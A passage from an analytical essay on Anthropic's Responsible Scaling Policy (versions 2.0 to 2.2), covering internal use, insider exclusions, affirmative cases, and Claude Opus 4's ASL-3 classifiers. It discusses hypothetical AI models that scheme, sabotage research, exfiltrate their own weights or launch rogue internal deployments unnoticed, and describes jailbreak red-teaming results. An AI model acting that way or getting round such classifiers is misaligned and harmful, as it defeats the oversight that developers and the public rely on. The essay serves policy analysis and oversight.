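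The second is a biologist who designs vaccines and needs the answer for her work. Anthropic has vetted her and her institute, and gives her a version of the model without the classifiers that would block her questions. This version does not have to pass the red-teaming for general access, but Anthropic must show that other controls make up for the missing classifiers. For example, it might accept requests only from the institute's computers, log them, have someone review the logs, and be ready to cut off her access.

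The third is an employee who normally uses the model to fix software. He is an internal user under the definition, so the Deployment Standard covers him, but the criteria do not specify which safeguards should apply to him. According to the changelog, there must be access controls and monitoring. Anthropic might give him the same version as the customer, with every classifier on. If he works on safety tests, he may have a version that never refuses. On the stricter reading of the rules, Anthropic must then be as confident about him as it is about the customer, and the same is true for the biologist.

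Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to run the same kind of automated detection on the employee's question as on the customer's, and keep the question and answer for at least 30 days. Under version 2.0, it could still do this, or use other safeguards if it made a good enough case for them.

### What disappeared from version 1.0

A comparison of the two versions' ASL-3 rules for use shows that Anthropic replaced a fixed rule with a goal in several cases, including the employee's.

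| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of internal use | All inputs and outputs, for at least 30 days | "Any necessary retention of logs", with no fixed period |
| Reinforcement learning | An example of internal use, with logs even of outputs used for training | No mention |
| Detection of misuse by employees | The same automated detection as for customers | Access controls and monitoring, according to the changelog |
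| Unexpected actions by the model | Monitoring of the internal logs for them | No mention |
| Time to fix a jailbreak | For example, half the time in which harm could occur | Promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in danger |
| Red-teaming | At least many dozens of hours per topic | No fixed number of hours |

The change to reinforcement learning may be the largest. Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to continue training a model if it met the ASL-3 Security Standard, even if it had not met the Deployment Standard. This rule appears in a footnote to a passage about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but the footnote refers to training without qualification. The rule and the definition of deployment based on users gave Anthropic good grounds for treating reinforcement learning as outside the Deployment Standard.

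None of this changed what Anthropic had to do that October, since all its models were still under the ASL-2 standards. Those standards had changed little and were still mostly rules for products, though Anthropic no longer listed the places where it ran its misuse classifiers. Anthropic also moved the exception for low-risk projects involving its own staff. In 2023, it "would consider" switching off its detection tools for such projects. In 2024, it put the exception among the rules for fine-tuning products and stated that "this tooling is disabled" in a very limited number of cases.

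### Outcomes instead of prescriptions

Anthropic called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It would specify what its safeguards had to achieve and choose the methods later, so it could adapt them as it learned more about the risks and possible defenses. The approach borrows from safety cases, which companies that run hazardous equipment often have to produce. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

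Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says the company learned in the first year that it needed more flexibility. Anthropic reviewed its compliance with version 1.0 and found a few lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. For instance, the most recent tests finished three days late, and some left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

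These lapses all concerned tests of what models could do, so they are a reason for more flexible testing. They provide little evidence about whether 30-day logs of internal use were a bad rule, because no model had yet reached the level at which Anthropic had to keep them. The stronger argument for dropping such details is that nobody in 2023 had built these safeguards for an ASL-3 model, and a rule written in advance might have forced the company to work on the wrong ones.

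Critics objected that goals are harder to check than rules. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a reader quoted a critic from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. The critic wrote that Anthropic was in effect asking for trust, because it had moved from specific measures to objectives that it would later show it had met. He had expected the policy to become more precise as the company gained experience. He argued that vaguer rules would make it easier for Anthropic to put growth ahead of safety when competition increased.

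A commenter who went through these claims one by one agreed that the policy was vaguer, but pointed out that the original wasn't very precise either. The commenter also thought the ASL-3 Deployment Standard was weaker than before. The changes didn't seem huge to them, but they wrote that "the new standard doesn't feel very meaningful".

Stein-Perlman took a more mixed view in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He thought it acceptable to postpone choosing safeguards, because the right ones are hard to work out in advance, and he liked the non-binding plans. But he did not think the new policy would be enough if other companies adopted it, or that it constrained Anthropic much. With fewer fixed rules, more depended on who decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and as far as he could see, the procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

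Anthropic would write a Safeguards Report explaining how it had met each criterion, and ask internal teams for criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The company would reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. About once a year, an outside reviewer would also check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but this review would "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could complete it without having to judge whether the safeguards were any good.

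Stein-Perlman wanted strong outside audits to fill this gap. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee replied that no organization he knew of could carry out such an audit at the time, and that the company was paying for new evaluators to get started. Someone from METR wrote that its capacity was limited, but that the bigger obstacle was how much access and information AI companies were willing to share, and that Anthropic could do substantially more. The commenter suggested that METR could, for instance, place an employee inside a company to observe its procedures, which would take less work than a full evaluation.

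Another reply defended the wording of the new ASL-3 Security Standard, which Stein-Perlman had called too vague. The commenter said it was clearer on the most important points, namely which attackers the company had to stop and how it should check that it could. Stein-Perlman changed his mind. He now thought broader commitments were better, because nobody knew which specific measures would matter most and committing to them would waste resources. He added that the strong versions of these broader commitments would need outside auditing.

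That defense works less well for the Deployment Standard. The Security Standard lists attackers, from criminal hackers to Anthropic's own employees, while the Deployment Standard refers only to "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources". The loss of detail is greater still for internal use. An auditor could have checked the old logging rule by asking for the last 30 days of records. To check the new one, the auditor would first have to decide which logs were necessary.

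### A model acting against its operators

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard addresses misuse by people, not harm that a model causes on its own. Anthropic acknowledged this next to the definition, where it said it expected to refine the framework for future risks such as "the risk that an AI system attempts to subvert the goals of its operators."

If the employee in the earlier example leaves the model running overnight to repair some software, and it tries to copy files to an outside server, he has not misused it. Red-teaming the public system would not necessarily have revealed the problem, and classifiers that look for questions about weapons would not detect it. Version 1.0 had at least required monitoring for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. When the new version came out, Stein-Perlman described a wider omission in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He wrote that, apart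 from a brief remark on models that can copy themselves, Anthropic said nothing about models that scheme or steal their own weights, or about how to control them.

In version 1.0, early signs that a model could replicate itself were enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 made such abilities a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed that they required ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first considered. Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case about misaligned goals once a model could automate AI research, but it had not yet worked out the details, and this requirement was separate from the Deployment Standard.

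### Models that the public never gets

Anthropic's disclosure commitments also depended on the kind of deployment. When it deployed a model, Anthropic would publish summaries of its reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, without the sensitive details. A footnote covered models that it did not deploy publicly and kept for training or limited deployments. For those, the company expected it would "likely instead share evaluation details with a relevant U.S. Government entity".

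The wording is cautious, and Anthropic did not name the government body or set a deadline. Anthropic made a firmer promise to notify the government if any model, released or not, needed more than the ASL-2 standards. Officials would then know that a dangerous model existed, but not necessarily how well the company was controlling its use.

Publishing detailed test results for an unreleased model might attract thieves or help rivals. But if Anthropic used a powerful model only inside the company, outsiders could not try it, and under the footnote they might not see even a summary of the tests. Anthropic's own employees would be the people most likely to learn about the model's risks. The company promised to share summaries of the reports with staff who had ordinary clearance, give a smaller group nearly complete versions, and let any of them report a breach of the policy anonymously.

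## Separate deployment and security standards, and the 2025 updates (versions 2.1 and 2.2)

In version 1.0, a model that reached ASL-3 needed both stronger safeguards against theft and stronger safeguards on use, regardless of which capability had placed it at that level. In version 2.0, Anthropic separated the two by giving each Capability Threshold its own list of Required Safeguards, and noted that "it may not be necessary to upgrade both the Deployment and Security Standards". A model could therefore have ASL-3 safeguards against theft and ASL-2 safeguards on use.

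### Thresholds and standards

Version 2.0 had two thresholds, one for weapons and one for automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a second weapons threshold and split the research threshold in two. "Baseline" in the table means the ASL-2 Deployment Standard, which applied to every model.

| Threshold | Version | Deployment Standard | Security Standard | Affirmative case |
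|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons threshold (CBRN-3): helping people with basic technical training | 2.0 and 2.1 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | No |
| CBRN-4: substantially helping state weapons programs | 2.1 | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | No |
| Automated research, as a single threshold | 2.0 | Baseline | At least ASL-3, higher expected | Expected |
| Research-automation threshold (AI R&D-4): doing all the work of a junior researcher | 2.1 | Baseline | ASL-3 | Required |
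| AI R&D-5: dramatically speeding up AI progress | 2.1 | Baseline | At least ASL-4 | Expected |

The weapons threshold calls for both the deployment and security standards because a chemistry student could get the same help from a jailbroken public model as from a stolen copy. Anthropic said it worried that many more people would become able to cause damage with such weapons, with no clear reason to expect defenses to improve as much.

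Anthropic worried that automated research could make AI development fast and unpredictable. It did not explain why the threshold for automated research needed no stronger Deployment Standard. The most likely reason is that the ASL-3 Deployment Standard was built for a different danger. Anthropic's 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described that standard as primarily about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. A classifier built to detect questions about nerve agents would flag little in a model's experiments on other AI models.

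Anthropic called the changes in version 2.1 minor clarifications, but they tightened one requirement for automated AI research and loosened another. Version 2.1 required an affirmative case for AI R&D-4, where version 2.0 had only "expected" one. Version 2.0 had also expected that automating even a junior researcher's work would require security good enough to stop a state. Version 2.1 kept that standard for AI R&D-5 but required only ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4, the junior-researcher level.

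The two research thresholds are far apart. Anthropic estimates that the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. This figure is the product of a 4.2-fold yearly increase in training compute, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, and an informally estimated 3-fold gain from improvements after training. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if it causes two years of such progress in one year, which is roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35). A model below that threshold could replace junior researchers and speed up AI development considerably, and still need only ASL-3 security.

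Version 2.1 also dropped Anthropic's promise to work out the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. Instead, the company would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This follows from separating the standards, because "the next level" means little for a model that is at ASL-3 in one respect and ASL-2 in another.

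In the Substack newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely nevertheless objected that Anthropic had released a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. An update to the article acknowledged that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, though the company's list of policy versions did not explicitly highlight it.

### Training with the Security Standard alone

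The policy separates the two standards furthest in a footnote that lets Anthropic continue training under the ASL-3 Security Standard without the Deployment Standard. The footnote belongs to a rule that applies when Anthropic has found that one model needs ASL-3 security, the security is not ready, and another model is already in training. During the new model's pretraining, Anthropic compares it with the first model. If the new model's effective compute equals or exceeds the first one's, Anthropic stops training it until the company has put the ASL-3 Security Standard in place and established that the standard is enough for the new model.

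Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic wrote that it could deploy and train models above a threshold once it had met the Required Safeguards, which for weapons include both the deployment and security standards. Without the footnote, a literal reading of that rule would have delayed training until the classifiers for customers were ready.

A footnote in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives a good reason to put security first at this stage. A company can easily end the risks from using a model by taking it off its public service or telling staff to stop using it. Training is harder to reverse, because the weights still exist after training stops and someone could steal them.

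The exemption covers only training. If employees begin using a partly trained model to write the company's code, they are internal users, and the Deployment Standard applies to them by definition.

The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the affirmative case requirement. Anthropic left the wording unchanged when it made the case a firm requirement in version 2.1, so the Security Standard "alone" was still enough to continue training. Taken literally, this would let the company keep training a model past the research threshold without first arguing that the model was safe. Anthropic may not have meant this, since the footnote mentions only the two standards. But METR warned that a model with unintended goals could misbehave even during training, and a case written only afterward would come too late to address that risk.

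### A model that does research and stays inside

Suppose Anthropic trains a model on very little biology. The model can do everything an entry-level remote researcher does, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments and reporting the results. It scores well below the weapons threshold in tests. Anthropic uses several thousand copies for its own research and never offers the model to anyone else.

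Real models reached the thresholds in a different order from the imaginary model. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because of weapons risks, and in February 2026 it judged that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the research threshold. The imaginary model is still useful because it shows what the research threshold requires by itself.

Anthropic must meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, which means being highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its model weights. It expected this to take roughly 5 to 10% of its employees working on security or closely related tasks.

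The company must also write the affirmative case, which identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. For the research model, the obvious risk is that it secretly plants flaws in the experiments or in the next model. The case would draw, as relevant, on what the model can do, evidence about its goals, safeguards such as monitoring, and the reasoning that connects them.

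Under the general rules, the baseline Deployment Standard still applies, so the model should be trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic must also check that the model is far enough from the thresholds that would require stronger safeguards, here the weapons threshold and AI R&D-5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the safeguards, and Anthropic must notify the US government that it has a model needing more than ASL-2 protection.

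It need not meet any of the seven criteria for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which include red-teaming by people trying to misuse the model, layered defenses against misuse and a plan for fixing jailbreaks quickly. The "access controls and monitoring" that Anthropic promised in its changelog for internal use do not apply either, because they were part of that standard. The policy allows Anthropic to offer monitoring as evidence but doesn't require it. Anthropic might well monitor the copies anyway, and its affirmative case would probably be weak if it didn't.

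The Required Safeguards applied even if internal use didn't count as deployment. The policy let Anthropic "deploy or store" a model past a threshold only after it had implemented them, and a model running in thousands of copies is at least being stored. The affirmative case depended even less on the definition of deployment, because a model's abilities triggered it, rather than its release to users. It was the closest thing in versions 2.0 to 2.2 to a rule written for internal use.

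The affirmative case is also the least specific requirement. It has no criteria, while the Deployment Standard has seven and the Security Standard has four. Anthropic did not define an acceptable level of risk, name anyone outside the company who had to read the case, or promise to publish it. The case concerns only models with misaligned goals. If an employee told the copies to hide a back door in the next model, the copies would be doing what their user wanted, so Anthropic would not have to discuss this in the case.

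### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic changed the Security Standard six weeks after version 2.1. The standard lists the attackers it is meant to stop, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. In a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic had promised to mitigate most insider risk, and had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled spy on the staff.

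Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, classifies insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access, while basic insiders have neither kind. The standard covers basic insiders but excludes sophisticated ones and anyone working for a state.

"Sophisticated" here refers to the access an insider can get, whatever their skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour's access to the right machine is a sophisticated insider, while a highly skilled hacker in the accounts department may be a basic one. The security standard still lists employees as potential attackers, but it no longer covers those best placed to steal the weights.

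Anthropic's changelog gives a separate reason for each threshold. At the weapons threshold, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that works on almost any forbidden question) than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal a model therefore add little to the total risk.

At the research threshold, the danger comes from "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage", in which a model damages the company's work from inside, so it generally does not depend on theft.

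The second reason is persuasive about the threat, but it makes the requirements look odd. The research threshold requires only one ASL-3 standard, the Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft. If theft is mostly irrelevant to the main danger, nearly all the protection against that danger has to come from the affirmative case.

Some security measures would still help against sabotage. For instance, the standard requires Anthropic to ensure that only trusted code runs in the systems used to build models, which could limit what a misaligned model could do. But the list of attackers includes only people and organizations, so Anthropic did not have to show that it could stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company.

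### An employee with access to the weights

If an Anthropic employee with permission to work with the weights of a model past the weapons threshold wanted to make a nerve agent, the safeguard that should stop him under version 2.2 would depend on how he went about it.

If an employee asks the company-wide chat tool for instructions, he is an internal user and the Deployment Standard covers him. Anthropic must have access controls and monitoring, according to the changelog of version 2.0. If he copies the weights to a drive and takes them home, that is theft, and the Security Standard covers it. But because he is a sophisticated insider, Anthropic does not have to show that it could have prevented the theft.

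He might also load the weights on one of the company's own machines, in his own session without classifiers, and question the model there. Nothing would leave the company. This is misuse by an employee, so by definition it falls under the Deployment Standard, but the classifiers and logs used to meet that standard are in the tools he has avoided. Stopping him requires security controls on the machines that process the weights, and the Security Standard excludes him because he can access those machines.

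So one standard nominally covers him, but in practice neither does unless Anthropic reads the Deployment Standard as requiring controls on direct use of the weights. The text is ambiguous, but a careful company would read it that way, since "access controls" could easily include them.

The research model in the earlier example is a clearer case. Its use falls under the baseline Deployment Standard, which was written mostly for products. The affirmative case concerns the model's goals, not those of the person using it. The ASL-2 Security Standard offers some protection because it calls for an insider-risk program that ties access to people's jobs, and for strict rules on where copies of the weights may go. But it is meant only to stop most opportunistic attackers.

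The exclusion allowed Anthropic to declare the ASL-3 Security Standard met without showing that its controls would stop these employees. It did not require Anthropic to remove any controls, and the company said it was committed to strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

### Criticism and Anthropic's answer

Anthropic announced its first ASL-3 protections on 22 May, eight days after the change took effect. The next day, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that he appreciated the protections, but that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work.

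He mainly objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how large the change was. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" were or how many people could use them. If the phrase included every way of working with the weights except a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion might apply to much of the technical staff. That would also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, and a company that cannot stop its engineers from stealing a model may not be able to stop an intruder using an engineer's account.

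Greenblatt also disputed both of Anthropic's reasons. He argued that people might steal a model with weapons capabilities for its other uses, and that it could then spread widely. He thought the theft of a model able to automate junior researchers mattered a great deal, because a hostile or less careful developer could use it to speed up AI development. He had some sympathy for the weaker rule for weapons. But ASL-3 security had to suffice from AI R&D-4 to just short of AI R&D-5, and he thought AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security.

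He also suspected that Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old standard when it decided that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection. If so, the company might have been in breach until it changed the rule. But he offered innocent explanations too, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. In its changelog, Anthropic explained why the stricter rule was unnecessary, but not why it made the change when it did.

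On its page of updates, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision, amending a footnote". A fuller defense came in November 2025, after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accused the company of breaking the rule even in its new form. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but Claude's weights were in many data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He said that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered it, its specialists would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably extract the weights.

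Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, gave a different answer in the comments on the post, saying that the May update put the threat outside the policy's scope. He read "insiders" to include people at partner companies, and linked to a definition by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to support him.

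Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people about the wording and thought this reading was idiosyncratic. He estimated that it would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, while readers he had talked to expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky then said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, a much smaller group than everyone who can access a machine holding them. He was not sure, "even after asking around", why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way, and said he would push for a clearer version.

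The exchange bears out Greenblatt's first objection, because six months after the change, a senior person at Anthropic could not explain a phrase that determined whom the company had to guard against. The exchange doesn't show that the weights were poorly protected. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon builds its cloud hardware so that no employee, whatever their privileges, can reach customers' data, and that an outside security firm had checked this. Habryka doubted that such protections would survive unlimited physical access, but he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless and mainly wanted the policy to be meaningful.

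Version 2.0's definition of users seems to make a cloud company's engineer an external user of the model. Under Karnofsky's reading, when the risk is theft, the same engineer could also be an insider whom the standard excludes.

He defended the exclusion by arguing that people who need access to do their jobs are hard to defend against, and that the company already has commercial reasons to keep that group small and vet its members. At this level of ability, he worried mostly about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat. This reasoning fits the weapons threshold well but is weaker at the research threshold, where the likely thief is a rival developer or a state.

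Version 3.0 again requires security to protect against insiders, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### Risks before release

The argument over insiders is part of a wider one about whether internal use needs its own safeguards. In January 2025, METR argued that testing just before release, the usual approach for AI models, suits products that mainly endanger their customers, such as cars and toys. It would suit AI too if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals of its own.

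METR wanted developers to secure the weights before building still more powerful models, and the pretraining rule in versions 2.0 to 2.2 requires roughly that. METR also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. Anthropic scheduled a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements, ideally finished within about a month. This could be long before release, but employees had to wait for the result only if their use counted as deployment.

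The policy's answer to misuse by employees is weaker, for the reasons the nerve agent example shows. METR was concerned about the occasional criminal employee, but it also objected to a few people, who could include the company's leaders, secretly choosing what to do with extremely powerful AI, and no threshold in the policy covers that.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) develop both the misalignment and the power arguments in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They work at or with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models. They define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", so under their definition an employee's use is clearly deployment. They also reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial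 release. Anthropic's broad and shifting use of the word is therefore not unusual.

They describe three ways internal use tends to differ from a public service. The model may run with fewer safeguards and more permissions. Some people, and possibly other AI systems, have privileged access to it. The company also uses it for its most valuable work, above all AI research.

In their first scenario, a company unknowingly gives this work to a scheming model, one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model gains access to computers, code and the training of its successors. It may also be doing the work of the safety researchers who might have caught it. In the second, AI research inside the company speeds up so much that a few people gain enormous economic or political power before anyone outside notices.

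The affirmative case is a partial response to the first scenario, and version 2.2's remark about internal sabotage shows that Anthropic took that scenario seriously. But the requirement applies only once a model can fully replace a junior researcher. Stix and colleagues want tests for scheming, and controls against it, before a highly advanced model is used internally at all. A model might do half of a junior researcher's work, with access to much of the company's code, without triggering the requirement. Anthropic could reply, perhaps rightly, that such a model isn't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. But the threshold measures only whether a model can replace a researcher, which is a different ability from sabotaging a researcher's work.

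The policy offered almost nothing on the second scenario. A model that sped up research enough would reach AI R&D-5, and Anthropic would then need much better security and probably another affirmative case. These would protect the company from spies and from its own model, but wouldn't limit what the company did with its lead. Stix and colleagues propose having a special board oversee internal deployment and sharing information about internal models with the government. Anthropic's policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

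*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds two dangers, that a model might leak its own code or corrupt the development of future models. The Security Standard's list of attackers covers neither, because it doesn't include a model as a possible thief or saboteur. An affirmative case would have to cover these dangers if they were among the most immediate and relevant risks.

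IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a different trigger, internal deployment. Whenever a developer deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this was safe. The content would resemble Anthropic's affirmative case, but the report would also cover threats from insiders, which Anthropic's did not. Most of those details would go to regulators in confidence.

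All three organizations also object to the secrecy of internal use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), users of public models find problems that companies often then fix, but there is no equivalent pressure inside a company. Anthropic's policy did little about this, since the company expected to share test details for internal models with the government instead of the public. METR itself accepted that openness can conflict with security, and that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft.

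### Few, known and monitored users

The case for lighter rules inside the company rests partly on its having far fewer employees than customers. If one person in a million would use a model to make a biological weapon, ten million customers would include about ten such people, while the chance of finding even one among 5,000 employees would be about half a percent. The company can also check employees' backgrounds before hiring them, monitor what they do on its systems, and dismiss them.

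Anthropic relied on this reasoning in May 2025 when it argued that a small number of employees hardly changed the risk from weapons. The reasoning fits the weapons threshold, which is based on the fear that many more people could cause such damage. It also explains why version 2.0 required red-teaming only for systems open to the public. Safeguards on the model itself matter most when a company cannot choose its users, and they interfere with safety testing inside the company.

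The numbers are less reassuring if the company attracts people with bad intentions. A state that wanted the model would try to place someone on the staff, so employees aren't a random sample of the public. The small number of employees also wouldn't matter if one of them passed the weights on to many people.

The argument mostly fails at the research threshold, because the danger there comes from the model rather than its users. Vetting an engineer doesn't show whether a model is misaligned, and an honest engineer can start thousands of copies of one that is. The risk depends on what the copies can access and whether anyone would notice what they were doing. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 partly reflect this by requiring an argument about the model's goals at the research threshold, rather than a stronger standard for its users.

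The argument also assumes that the company monitors its internal users. The changelog required this monitoring above the weapons threshold. If a model only automated research, Anthropic had to protect it from theft and argue that its goals were under control, but did not have to monitor how employees used it. Outsiders can test whether monitoring inside a company works. Wiblin (2026) described how a METR red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to find a way an evil Claude could launch a rogue deployment there without getting caught.

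## Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: the ASL-3 Deployment Standard applied

On 22 May 2025, with version 2.2 of the policy in force, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3 safeguards. It explained the decision in an announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, and in a longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The *System Card* (2025) describes the model's abilities and tests. Anthropic also published a redacted copy of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

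These documents contain a good deal about how Anthropic protected the model from its customers but very little about the other people who used it.

### Why the model needed ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much.

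Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at ratios up to 2.8 and significantly higher at ratios of 5 or more. The result was within the acceptable range, but each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Other tests were more worrying. On one long virology task, the model's best score in five attempts was 0.83, and Anthropic treated any score above 0.8 as a sign that a model belonged at ASL-3. On a second task it scored 0.72, where a score below 0.5 would have led Anthropic to rule out ASL-3. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte noted substantially higher risk in some parts of the process, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family, reached a ratio of only 1.7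 in the trial, and Anthropic released it under the ASL-2 standard.

Anthropic called the ASL-3 safeguards precautionary and said it might remove them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. The word "precautionary" is slightly misleading, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and version 2.2 therefore required the safeguards by the time of release. Only the early preparation was voluntary. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary.

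The policy also required Anthropic to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic did so without having publicly defined ASL-4, although its 2023 policy had promised a definition by then. When Garrison Lovely asked about this for *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards before specifying them because version 2.2 compared the model with the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, which was defined.

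### What the safeguards covered

Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, that blocked a narrow range of harmful information. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing forbidden uses, permissible uses that touch on weapons, and clearly harmless uses. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart.

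Slower, more powerful classifiers checked the traffic afterward for jailbreaks the first set had missed. Anthropic also offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. It expected to fix many weaknesses by adjusting the classifiers, often within one to ten days. More fundamental weaknesses could take weeks or months.

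The weapons threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering whether to add some of the others. A chemistry student trying to make a nerve agent would therefore have faced a model trained to refuse, but no classifier built to catch nerve-agent questions. Anthropic mentioned "some mitigations for chemical risks" in the system card without describing them.

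The measures did not aim to stop people from getting single, commonly available facts either, such as the chemical formula for sarin. They also did not aim to address jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions, or anything unrelated to these weapons, including cyberattacks.

Anthropic could regard this as enough because of how it interpreted the standard. In the Safeguards Report, it took robustness against persistent misuse to mean identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and creating significant obstacles to them. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, but thought they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits.

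Anthropic based the interpretation on its expectation that an attacker without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak that kept working. When it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use such jailbreaks, so making them rare would remove the clearest danger. The company conceded that it had less protection against people who needed only a little help or who took a different route to a weapon, and it wasn't certain how likely these cases were.

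### How well they worked and what they cost

All the published figures come from Anthropic. Its largest test was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. In an earlier test, 405 invited people spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that got nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

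Neither test used the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4. The released classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be easier to get around. They also covered biology, while the public challenge was about chemistry.

Anthropic relied more on automated tests for the system it was about to release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts that used known jailbreaking methods to disguise 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks collected through Anthropic's rewards program, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system.

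These are good results against known attacks, but Anthropic did not expect its safeguards to stop every new one. It estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. A person who plans to spend months on a weapon could also spend 50 hours finding a private jailbreak, although the four people who succeeded in the challenge were probably much better at jailbreaking than the average terrorist. Anthropic answered that the attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before any bug bounty participant did, because Anthropic would fix the weakness once it knew about it.

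Anthropic had some evidence that fixes could be quick. In one experiment, the company trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks and tested it on later ones, whose success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although putting one into service could take days.

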